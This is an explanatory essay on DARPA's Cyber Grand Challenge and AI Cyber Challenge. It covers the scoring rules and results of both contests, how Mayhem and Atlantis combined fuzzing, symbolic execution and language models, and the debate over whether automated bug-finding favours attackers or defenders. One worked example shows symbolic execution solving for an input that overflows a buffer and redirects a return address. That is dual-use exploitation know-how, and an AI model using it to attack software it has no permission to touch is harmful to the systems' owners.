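# What DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge showed about automated defense

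## The two contests and the dispute over what they proved

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023–2025) were public contests for machines that find and repair software security flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, ran both. Its officials presented each result as evidence that automation can remove attackers' long-held advantage over defenders. Other observers saw the machines as better tools for attackers, or as an impressive demonstration that did not solve the everyday problems of computer security.

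### Flaws, attacks and repairs

Programmers write software as source code, in a language such as C or Java that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiled program, or binary, has lost most of the names and structure that made the source readable, so anyone looking for a flaw in it must first work out what it does. Companies that sell software often ship only the binary. Open-source projects publish the source and let anyone inspect it or propose changes.

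A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not, such as reveal a stored password. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to a program meant to remove a vulnerability and keep everything else working. Without the requirement to keep everything else working, a programmer could stop many attacks by switching off the faulty feature. A zero-day is a real vulnerability that the software's maintainers did not know about, so they have had zero days to prepare a patch.

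The organizers of both contests wanted evidence that a flaw was real. This evidence, called a proof of vulnerability, is an input that triggers the flaw, for example one that crashes the program. It need not be a working attack. A common way to look for such inputs is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A cyber reasoning system is a machine that combines fuzzing with other techniques to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities. Its builders may spend years preparing it, but they can't intervene once the contest starts.

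### The contests of 2016 and 2025

DARPA (2013) announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October 2013 as the first tournament for fully automatic network defense. According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams registered, 28 reached the qualifying event in June 2015, and seven advanced to the final, with $750,000 each to prepare. On 4 August 2016, in Las Vegas, their machines played capture the flag, in which each side guards its own programs while trying to break into the others'. The organizers had written the programs for the contest, and the machines had to analyze them in compiled form. Everything ran on DECREE, an extension of Linux that DARPA had made incompatible with any other software to keep the research safe. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh startup ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. After an audit, DARPA (2016) confirmed TECHx's Xandra in second place ($1 million) and Shellphish's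 Mechanical Phish in third ($750,000).

AIxCC opened in August 2023, when DARPA (2023) enlisted Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to give competitors access to their technology. The 2016 teams did not have large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 42 entrants, seven of which reached the final. Each finalist won $2 million at the semifinal in August 2024, on the condition that it later release its system as open source (DARPA, 2024). In the final, the systems had about 143 hours to work on 53 challenge projects built from open-source C and Java software. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with its system Atlantis. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.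 DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the total prize fund at $29.5 million.

The main difference is that in 2016 the machines attacked one another and defended compiled programs written only for the game, while in 2025 they repaired the source code of real projects and no opponent attacked them. Team Atlanta's own technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), presents this as a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployable tools. That seems fair for the software, but the organizers had planted most of the flaws in the 2025 final, and neither contest tested a machine defending real software against an attacker.

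### Automation as the defender's advantage

Mike Walker, the DARPA program manager who launched the 2016 contest, took the optimistic position on the day of the final. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), he called the result "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible" and said he was confident it would hasten the day when attackers lose their "inherent advantage". One machine can show that such defense is possible by succeeding once, even on a toy system, but whether that success hastens the day Walker predicted depends on what attackers, vendors and users do afterwards.

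Walker seems to have known this. Three weeks earlier, he had said in a DARPA announcement (2016) that even a clear proof of concept would be revolutionary, and that he did not expect any machine to beat human players. At the award ceremony he compared the 2016 machines to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's self-driving race in 2005 but could not drive on streets or handle traffic. The Defense Department's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* reported that he told the audience the contest's bugs were less complex than real ones and the prototypes still needed a huge amount of engineering before they could be used on working networks.

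Nine years later, DARPA's leaders claimed more. Stephen Winchell, the agency's director, said in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". According to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, Kathleen Fisher, who headed the responsible DARPA office, told reporters that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding flaws and, more importantly, fixing them. The program manager, Andrew Carney, said of the results, "This is the new floor," as quoted by Sabin (2025) in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

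Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Defenders lose because finding and fixing flaws is slow, costly and dependent on a small number of experts.
2. Machines can do both quickly and cheaply.
3. Releasing the machines openly puts them in defenders' hands.
4. So automation moves the balance toward defenders.

DARPA held the first contest because it thought patching was too slow. On its program page, it called patching an "artisanal approach" that could take months and said the resulting insecurity "favors attackers over defenders," wording it kept nearly unchanged through the final. Its standard example was Heartbleed, a vulnerability that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in 2014. By then, it had left about half a million secure servers open to theft. Walker wanted machines that could fix flaws in seconds rather than in up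 to a year. By 2025, DARPA reported an average of 45 minutes per submitted patch and about $152 per contest task.

Open release matters much more to the 2025 version of the argument. After the earlier final, DARPA published the code that the systems had produced for study. In AIxCC it required the finalists to publish the systems themselves, and Winchell said that four of the seven were "immediately" available to defenders. Defenders could download them, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable outside their original teams", because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, so they had little reason to disparage the systems, though they did have a replacement framework to offer. They then got Atlantis running in that framework, which suggests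 that the third premise failed at first for a reason that engineers can fix.

### The same machine in an attacker's hands

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published its objection on the day of the 2016 final. Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016) names the three staff members behind it: Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula. They liked the contest, and they granted that machines which scan all exposed software might even the odds for defenders. Their worry, as EFF set it out, had roughly this form:

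1. A tool that finds vulnerabilities in order to patch them may need only small changes to find and exploit them instead.
2. Automation makes attacks cheap, so targets that were not worth a skilled attacker's time become worth attacking.
3. Many of those targets cannot receive patches, so the defensive use of the same tool does nothing for them.
4. So attackers may gain more than defenders do.

EFF used an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat to show how automation changes the effort an attack requires. Breaking into it might take a hacker days or weeks and yield only a few machines of little use, so nobody bothers. A tool that finds and exploits flaws in any software it meets would make it worthwhile to attack all such devices at once. At the extreme, EFF imagined a successor to the Morris worm, the self-spreading program of 1988, that discovers zero-days as it spreads. Automatic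 patching would be the natural answer, but some devices can be updated only through a physical connection, and manufacturers stop supporting others long before their owners stop using them.

EFF asked researchers to take precautions in proportion to the risk, but it did not want DARPA to stop. It accepted that DECREE made the 2016 machines fairly harmless, because they would need heavy modification to work on ordinary computers. It then asked what would happen if a later contest targeted commonplace software, as AIxCC went on to do. EFF had also considered it important whether a tool stops at inputs that crash a program or goes on to automate the attack. AIxCC's 2025 rules required only an input that triggers abnormal behavior, such as a crash, and then a patch, not an automated attack.

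Two weeks after the 2016 final, Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016) dismissed EFF's post as panic over "a glorified bug-finding competition" and objected that people with bad intentions do not follow researchers' rules. The objection counts against EFF's remedy but not against the premises behind it. The same article quotes ForAllSecure arguing that a team which works only on defense will always be "playing catch-up", which comes close to conceding that attack and defense draw on the same skill. The company hoped to use Mayhem to check the world's software for bugs.

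Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) present a version of this position in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They argue that defenders have always counted on some time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known, but AI agents are now taking that time away and turning rare expertise into something an average criminal can buy. These developments, they write, "threaten to tip the scales completely" toward attackers unless new forms of AI-assisted defense arise. They cite AIxCC as evidence, saying the teams "collectively found 54 new vulnerabilities". However, DARPA's figure of 54 counts planted vulnerabilities, and the machines found another 18 that were real. The error weakens the evidence from AIxCC, but the essay also cites criminals who were already using AI to break into networks.

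Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security writer, expected AI to "tip the scales more toward defense" because defense was behind as a result of relying on humans, who are slow and easily bored (*Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, 2018). At the RSA Conference, a large industry gathering, he predicted that AI hacking would favor the defense "in the end", after a dangerous transition in which attackers take advantage of old code (Infosecurity Magazine, *#RSAC*). He still gave defenders the advantage in new software in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), but he was unsure about old software. He doubted that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a good patch takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole program.

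Schneier and Walker, then, differ mostly on how long the transition will last and how much damage it will do. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan think there could be "a few years of constant hacks". Schneier's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* presents a forecast by Miessler, a security writer, who expects attackers to have the advantage for three to five years, and longer against weak defenders. After that he expects defenders to win because they can see their own systems from the inside. Some security leaders working through the transition sound less relaxed. In March 2026, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

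### A demonstration, with the obstacle elsewhere

Brookings' commentary on the 2016 final, *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, argues that even if everything DARPA reported is true, it may not matter much to the people who run computer networks. It says the problem facing security staff "is seldom technological". A machine that finds a flaw in a commercial product cannot fix it, because the vendor controls the code and may be slow to publish a patch. Once a patch exists, the security team often has to wait for a weekly or monthly slot in which the business allows changes. Some equipment is so old and fragile that staff may not even scan it, for fear of crashing a server that does something important, "though no one is quite sure what". If these are the real delays, a machine that writes patches in seconds speeds up a step that was not causing them. The commentary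 therefore treats the contest as a "technology demonstration project", not a model for the future of security.

Walker would probably not have disagreed with the word "demonstration", given what he said about Stanley. The dispute is over the exposure window, the time from when an attacker can exploit a flaw to when the patch is installed on the machines that need it. DARPA treats writing the patch as the slow part, while Brookings attributes the delay to vendors and installation.

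AIxCC partly answers this, because the 2025 machines repaired open-source software, which Brookings had acknowledged customers can alter, unlike most commercial products. At the launch, DARPA cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source software is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks. But focusing on open source does not solve the problem of monthly change slots or of controllers running code from the 1990s. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same objection to the wider debate on AI. Well-equipped companies may come out ahead, but most companies are what the paper calls "trailing-edge organizations", with legacy software, thin security staff and slow patching. DARPA's organizers appear to take the problem seriously. Sabin reports that they had met regularly with more than 40 government agencies about using the tools, and that they would pay a further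 $1.4 million only as the teams showed that critical infrastructure organizations were using them.

This third position implies some advantage for attackers, who do not have to wait for a change slot. Brookings itself called the 2016 technology a "force multiplier" for offensive teams and found it "less helpful" to defenders, so anyone who thinks installation is the bottleneck also has reason to share EFF's worry.

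### Where the positions part

Asking whether AI favors attackers or defenders in general is probably not useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways in which AI may affect the balance, and they do not all favor the same side. The people quoted above disagree about narrower questions, on which the contests and later events offer some evidence. Could machines in 2016 defend software alone, as Walker's proof of principle requires, or only inside a game built to suit them? How good were the discoveries and repairs that AI systems made in real software in 2025? Does faster repair help defenders more than attackers when other people have to install the patches and attackers have machines of their own?

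## Whether machines could defend software without people in 2016

In the 2016 final, seven machines attacked and patched software for about nine hours without human help. This supports Walker's claim that machine-speed defense was possible, but it doesn't show how well the machines defended. An analyst who later studied the scores found that five of the seven would have scored higher by doing nothing, partly because of how the game awarded points.

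### The game and its operating system

The organizers prepared 82 programs for the final, each a small network service with at least one planted vulnerability. All seven machines received the same compiled copies. The game ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes, and in most rounds 15 programs counted toward the score. A machine could submit a patched copy of any of its own programs, or an exploit to use against an opponent's copy. DARPA's computers ran the exploits and automatically tested whether each patched program still worked.

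To prove a vulnerability in the final, an exploit had to either crash the program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, which represented taking control of the computer, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data. A crash without those register values did not count.

DECREE made all this much easier than it would have been on an ordinary computer. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do tasks such as opening files or sending data, and an analysis tool needs a model of what every call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls. DECREE had no files and only seven calls, which covered sending, receiving and waiting for data, claiming and releasing memory, random numbers and stopping. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) wrote that many of its members considered DECREE the biggest factor in making the contest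 possible with the technology of the time. The team's machine could also handle Linux programs, but only those that used a very limited set of system calls.

### The qualifier of 2015

In June 2015, the teams' machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. LegitBS, the group that ran the capture-the-flag contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, reported that the machines together found flaws in "more than 99" of them. In this round, a crash counted as proof of a flaw. The organizers also ran their own attacks against every patched program, and a machine had to stop at least one of those attacks to score any points for that program.

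Trail of Bits, the security firm that later came second in AIxCC, found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but finished ninth, two places short of the final. According to its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the patched programs were too slow. Its machine added a check to every memory access it could not prove safe, and shut the program down cleanly if a check failed. This let it protect programs in which it had found no flaw, but the checks took time, and the official tools measured a median of 76% extra processor time.

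The company had expected much less overhead. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a machine to them, and in the company's own measurements even its slowest method had an overhead of 33%. The company had therefore worked on saving memory at the expense of processor time. By its own measurements it would have scored 106 points and come second, but its official score was 21.36.

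Trail of Bits nevertheless said the result proved "without a doubt" that a machine could do the work of a talented software auditor. That claim was reasonable for finding flaws in small programs. The repairs were less convincing. Of the 94 rewritten programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 no longer worked. The machine produced a fully working repair for about 43% of the programs it received, and many of the repaired programs ran slowly.

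### How Mayhem found and patched flaws

Mayhem came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University led by David Brumley, who co-founded ForAllSecure. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an early version that already worked on compiled programs and supplied a working exploit with every bug it reported. Its main technique was symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the code.

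Suppose a program reads a number *x* and then a name. If 3*x* + 1 = 7,000, it copies the name into a space of 20 bytes without checking the length. Otherwise it stops. Symbolic execution would deal with this program as follows:

1. It follows the program's instructions with *x* left as an unknown.
2. At the branch, it records a condition for each path: 3*x* + 1 = 7,000 for the path that copies the name, and 3*x* + 1 ≠ 7,000 for the path that stops.
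3. It passes the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations. The solver returns *x* = 2,333, so the machine now has an input that reaches the copying code.
4. It continues with the name as an unknown too. A name that is too long overwrites the return address, a stored value that tells the program where to go next. The solver can then look for a name that sends the program to a place the attacker has chosen.

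A fuzzer trying random 32-bit numbers would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that branch on each attempt. Once it has an input that begins with 2,333, it can quickly try longer and longer names until the program crashes. Symbolic execution can get past such a branch but struggles when there are many branches, because each one can double the number of paths, and 30 in a row can produce more than a billion.

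Mayhem ran both fuzzing and symbolic execution and passed inputs between them. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reported that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs Mayhem discovered in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. Those figures probably understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of the code before the fuzzer took over and was credited with the bug.

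Mayhem could patch a program in two ways. One was hardening, which added general protections to the whole compiled program whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw. If it had found a particular bug, it could also rewrite the code around that bug, which in the example would mean rejecting names longer than 20 bytes. Mayhem generated tests from the original program as soon as it arrived, then ran them on each patched version to check for broken functions or slowdowns. It then had to decide whether to use any of the patches.

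### When a patch was worth its cost

The answer depended on the scoring. For each program in each round, a machine received:

**availability × security × evaluation × 100**

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents that the machine exploited. A perfect machine therefore got 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points. A machine that did nothing got 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 if no opponent had a working exploit, and 100 if one did.

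fuzyll (2016), the analyst who checked the scores, had to piece this formula together from a brochure and the qualifier's rules. Team Shellphish later confirmed it, as did the organizers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*.

Installing a patch set a program's availability to zero for one round, during which opponents could download the new version and study it. If nobody was attacking the program, the team lost 200 points and could not earn them back. If the program was under attack in every round, the team lost 100 points at first and then gained 100 per round, so it recovered the loss one round later. Patches that added more than 5% to a program's running time or memory use kept losing points, and Brumley said that in those cases it could be better to keep running the flawed original unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Mayhem patched only 10 programs in the final,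 by Team Shellphish's count.

Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's machine, found flaws in much the same way. Its fuzzer did most of the exploring, and it used symbolic execution only on inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting. But its patches were all general hardening that did not use what it knew about a particular flaw, and it tried to patch everything. The team had assumed that the machines would exploit about 70% of the programs, but they exploited 20 of the 82.

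Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 challenges, but had to withdraw 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% had failed. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to the downtime alone. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recalculated the game in *Mechanical Phish* and reported that the machine would have placed second if it had never patched. It would have placed first, with 271,506 points, if it had patched each program only after launching its own exploit against that program. These recalculations assume that the opponents would have behaved the same way, and the team pointed out that every competitor could tell a similar story.

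Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs, more than any other machine, and opponents exploited it on only 12, fewer than for any other machine. The security blog mechanicalnull reports that it was also the only machine to exploit a remake of crackaddr, a famous flaw that a commentator at the final called "the Everest of program analysis". It was weaker at deciding what to do with its results. In round 39, it patched one program and the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped. It then withdrew those patches too, and in the next round it scored 1,048 points when an idle machine would have scored 2,900. Price and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one program was using too much of a processor that the others shared. A human operator might have identified the cause, but nobody could intervene.

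### The machine that did nothing

fuzyll used the data DARPA had released to calculate what a machine would have scored if it had never patched or attacked anything:

| Machine | Points | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| *Doing nothing* | *258,500* | |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
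| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

A machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. The theoretical maximum score was 568,800, but that was not a realistic target.

 A machine could reach it only by exploiting all six opponents on every program in every round, which competent opponents would have prevented.

Leaving programs unpatched scored well because successful attacks were rare. The totals imply that somebody had a working exploit in only 259 of the 1,422 cases (about 18%) in which a program was scored in a round. In the rest, an unpatched program earned full marks for security.

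Mayhem was idle for much of the final. fuzyll says it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data, while Team Shellphish found that Mayhem's last successful exploit came in round 49 and that it was offline for most of the second half. The scores are consistent with a long failure, since Mayhem earned exactly what an idle machine would have earned in every round from 71 to 94. It built its entire lead over an idle machine, 11,701 points, by the end of round 29, and scored about 20% more than one between rounds 7 and 29. This suggests that Mayhem was useful while it worked but could not run unattended for a day.

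fuzyll gave two caveats. The analysis trusts the organizers' scoring of each round. It may also flatter the idle machine, because some exploits may have failed against every patched opponent and yet would have worked on a machine that never patched. Team Shellphish made a harsher assumption, that once an exploit had worked on anyone it would hit the idle machine in every later round, and still got 255,678 points and third place. It doubted that patches had hidden many exploits, given how few programs Mayhem had patched.

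fuzyll still thought the game was well designed. General hardening already existed, and DARPA wanted machines that could understand a particular flaw and fix it. Under the final's rules, only a machine with both a patch and an exploit could score consistently well. On this view, the idle machine's high score reflects how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were.

This is persuasive about attack but less so about patching. All 82 challenges contained flaws, and a machine that did nothing would have received full security marks for the 62 that nobody exploited, while leaving them open to a better attacker. A machine that correctly repaired those programs would have lost points. Price and colleagues accept that running the organizers' own attacks in the final might have encouraged more defense and better shown the machines' patching ability. The qualifier is better evidence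 on repair because doing nothing there scored zero. Shellphish's machine prevented crashes in 49 of the qualifier's roughly 130 programs.

### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem then played in DEF CON's own contest that week, which LegitBS had redesigned to match DARPA's format so that the winning machine could enter. Walker said beforehand in DARPA's announcement that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's hacking team PPP, scored 113,555.

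Brumley, who also mentored PPP, called Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days and finished only 1,321 points behind the team above it. The small gap may not mean much, because the format gave points for programs that nobody attacked, which kept weak players close to the others. A better sign of Mayhem's ability is that it worked out how to exploit a line of code that PPP had suspected was flawed but could not exploit.

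Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest, where it let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. The machine used their interactions with each program as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. They took this as a reason to develop systems that ask people for help, whereas DARPA had set out to test full autonomy.

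### Mayhem as a product

ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial tool, and Brumley put its offensive abilities aside, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. CyberScoop (2017) reported that the company had a Pentagon contract whose listed uses included "custom patching" and continuous testing for ways to break in. ForAllSecure later wrote in *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* that "harden" is probably a better term than "patch" for what Mayhem did to programs in 2016.

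Accounts of Mayhem's use describe customers using it to find flaws. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* lists the US Air Force, Navy and Army and the internet company Cloudflare as users, and describes a $45 million Pentagon contract to find bugs in military software. Mayhem had found flaws in Netflix software, in the control software of a passenger plane and in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices. Brumley said the tool was meant to make human experts more productive, not to replace them.

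*The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how Trail of Bits also used its machine in commercial code audits. The security company Bugcrowd has since bought ForAllSecure, by then renamed Mayhem Security. Computer Weekly's *Bugcrowd brings Mayhem AI to bear on ethical hacking community* describes the product as continuous security testing and reports that the company also supplies practice environments where developers of large language models train AI agents.

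## How well AI systems found and repaired flaws in real software in 2025

In the AIxCC final, seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. The repairs were less reliable than the discoveries. About half of the distinct patches the teams submitted were wrong, and tests with newer models in 2026 still found many patches that stop a crash without properly fixing the flaw.

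### The task and its scoring

A fuzzer gets its inputs into the code through a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. A person normally has to decide which parts should have one. In the final, the organizers supplied the harnesses, and the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the 53 projects had no harness and that the organizers left those five out of the scoring. We can therefore learn little from the results about software that nobody has prepared for fuzzing.

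In 16 of the 48 scored projects, the systems had 12 hours to search the whole codebase. In the other 32, they received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws it introduced. The codebases ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model could not just recall a published fix.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was correct, and up to 7 for a bundle that correctly linked its findings about one flaw. A wrong bundle could cost as much as 7. Points for a patch fell as time passed:

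**6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × share of time left)**

An immediate patch earned 6 points, one at half time 4.5, and one at the deadline 3. The organizers then multiplied each team's points on a project by its accuracy multiplier:

**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

Here *r* is the share of the team's submissions on that project that were accurate. A team that was right nine times out of ten lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. *ATLANTIS* describes the effect of false submissions on the score as significant, but the formula looks lenient. A maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would have to review both, and would probably consider that a bigger problem than a 6% penalty implies. Still, Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without it, Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

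### How Atlantis joined language models to fuzzing

Random changes to an input rarely produce a valid PDF form or a correctly compressed file. A language model can read the code that parses the file and work out the format, but it is slower than a fuzzer and makes mistakes. Atlantis ran both and passed inputs between them:

1. A language model reads a harness and the code behind it, then writes inputs in the right format, or a script that generates them.
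2. Fuzzers use those inputs as starting points and vary them. Team Atlanta planned for about 1,500 processor cores on a whole-codebase project and 3,000 on a recent change.
3. When the fuzzers get stuck at a branch, a model reads the code there and writes an input meant to pass it.
4. Other agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a debugger, look for suspicious code. They try to write an input that reaches it and then one that triggers the flaw.
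5. The fuzzers receive the failed attempts too, because a small variation may turn a near miss into a crash.

Atlantis was also the only finalist to combine fuzzing with a form of symbolic execution, the technique at the center of Mayhem.

Once Atlantis had an input that crashed a program, it could call on eight patching agents. The team had built six and added two existing coding tools, Aider and SWE-agent. The agents worked differently so that one might succeed where another failed. One, for instance, confined each patch to a single function. Atlantis rebuilt the program with each proposed patch, reran the crashing input and ran the project's own tests. It stopped as soon as one agent's patch passed, then checked that patch against its other proofs of vulnerability before submitting it.

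*Prism* (2026), a paper on another of the eight agents, reports that the agent fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws in its developers' own test. It fixed only 13 of 21 flaws where the code to change did not appear in the crash report. Nearly every later test of AI-written patches found the same difficulty.

### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 (77%) of the 70 vulnerabilities planted in the final and patched 43 (61%). The contest administrator later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they found.

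At the 2024 semifinal, teams had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. Better AI probably explains much of the improvement since then, but the rules had also changed. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its system had first proved the flaw, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. For the final, the organizers dropped that condition and gave teams three unscored practice rounds.

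The headline totals also combine results from seven systems, whereas most defenders would presumably run one. The table's count of flaws found comes from *ATLANTIS*, and its patch and spending records come from Zhang and colleagues. The table leaves out duplicate patches.

| Team | Flaws found | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% | $103,300 |
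| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 of 24 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 of 63 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 of 60 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 of 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 of 4 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | $7,800 |

The seven teams submitted 202 patches, of which 99 were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain accounted for most of the failures, largely because each submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two projects. The other five teams' patches were correct 82% of the time.

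When DARPA announced the winners, it reported that the systems had found 18 zero-days and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later used the full contest database and counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Neither source explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that the organizers had not finished sorting the findings by the time of the announcement. On the later count, the systems patched 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that success on planted flaws may overstate success on real ones. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs, although six of the 18 flaws were in C.

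### What a patch cost

The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines DARPA's figure of about $152 per contest task as the cost per success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a bundle. The figure is therefore not the price of a patch. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models.

Dividing that total by the 43 planted flaws patched gives about $8,300 each. This overestimates the cost of a patch, because the seven teams often repeated one another's work and the money also paid for proofs, bundles and zero-days. Individual teams' spending gives a fairer estimate. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch, Trail of Bits $2,100 and Theori $1,600, including the cost of finding the flaws.

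The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. At that price, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but the records in Zhang and colleagues' paper contain only about 430 correct submissions of all kinds after duplicates are removed. DARPA probably counted the duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same planted flaw.

These figures exclude development, for which each team had another $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of language-model credits. They also exclude the time people spent checking the patches.

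### How hard the planted flaws were

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed account of the final. Zhang's group includes members of three competing teams, Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest. A gift from Team Atlanta paid for part of the work. But the group had records that no outsider had, and it reports its own systems' failures. For instance, Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, silently failed on every challenge built from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

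To measure how hard the planted flaws were to find, the researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours on each harness that could reach one. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The fuzzer had some advantage over the contest systems, because the researchers had already picked out the right harnesses, while those systems had to divide their effort among 301.

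The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. For 15 of them, the systems had a recent change to examine, and a language model could read it and write an input aimed at it. Other flaws lay behind conditions that random inputs almost never meet, such as a layer of compression or a required text pattern. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage. That seems right, since three teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing and still found several of these flaws. However, nobody has rerun the systems with the models switched off.

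Some contest systems missed a flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, because they tested the input that triggered it only once. The flaw caused a crash only the second time the program received the input, so these systems discarded a valid proof. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth. The likely cause was Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, whose compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

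Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran the plain fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. As with the idle machine of 2016, the ranking is therefore a poor guide to whose techniques were best. The estimate is more encouraging for defenders, because engineers know how to make software more reliable.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

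The researchers also gave all 63 planted flaws to two simple patching agents. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. For each flaw, they received the input that crashed the program and the crash report. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and passed the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

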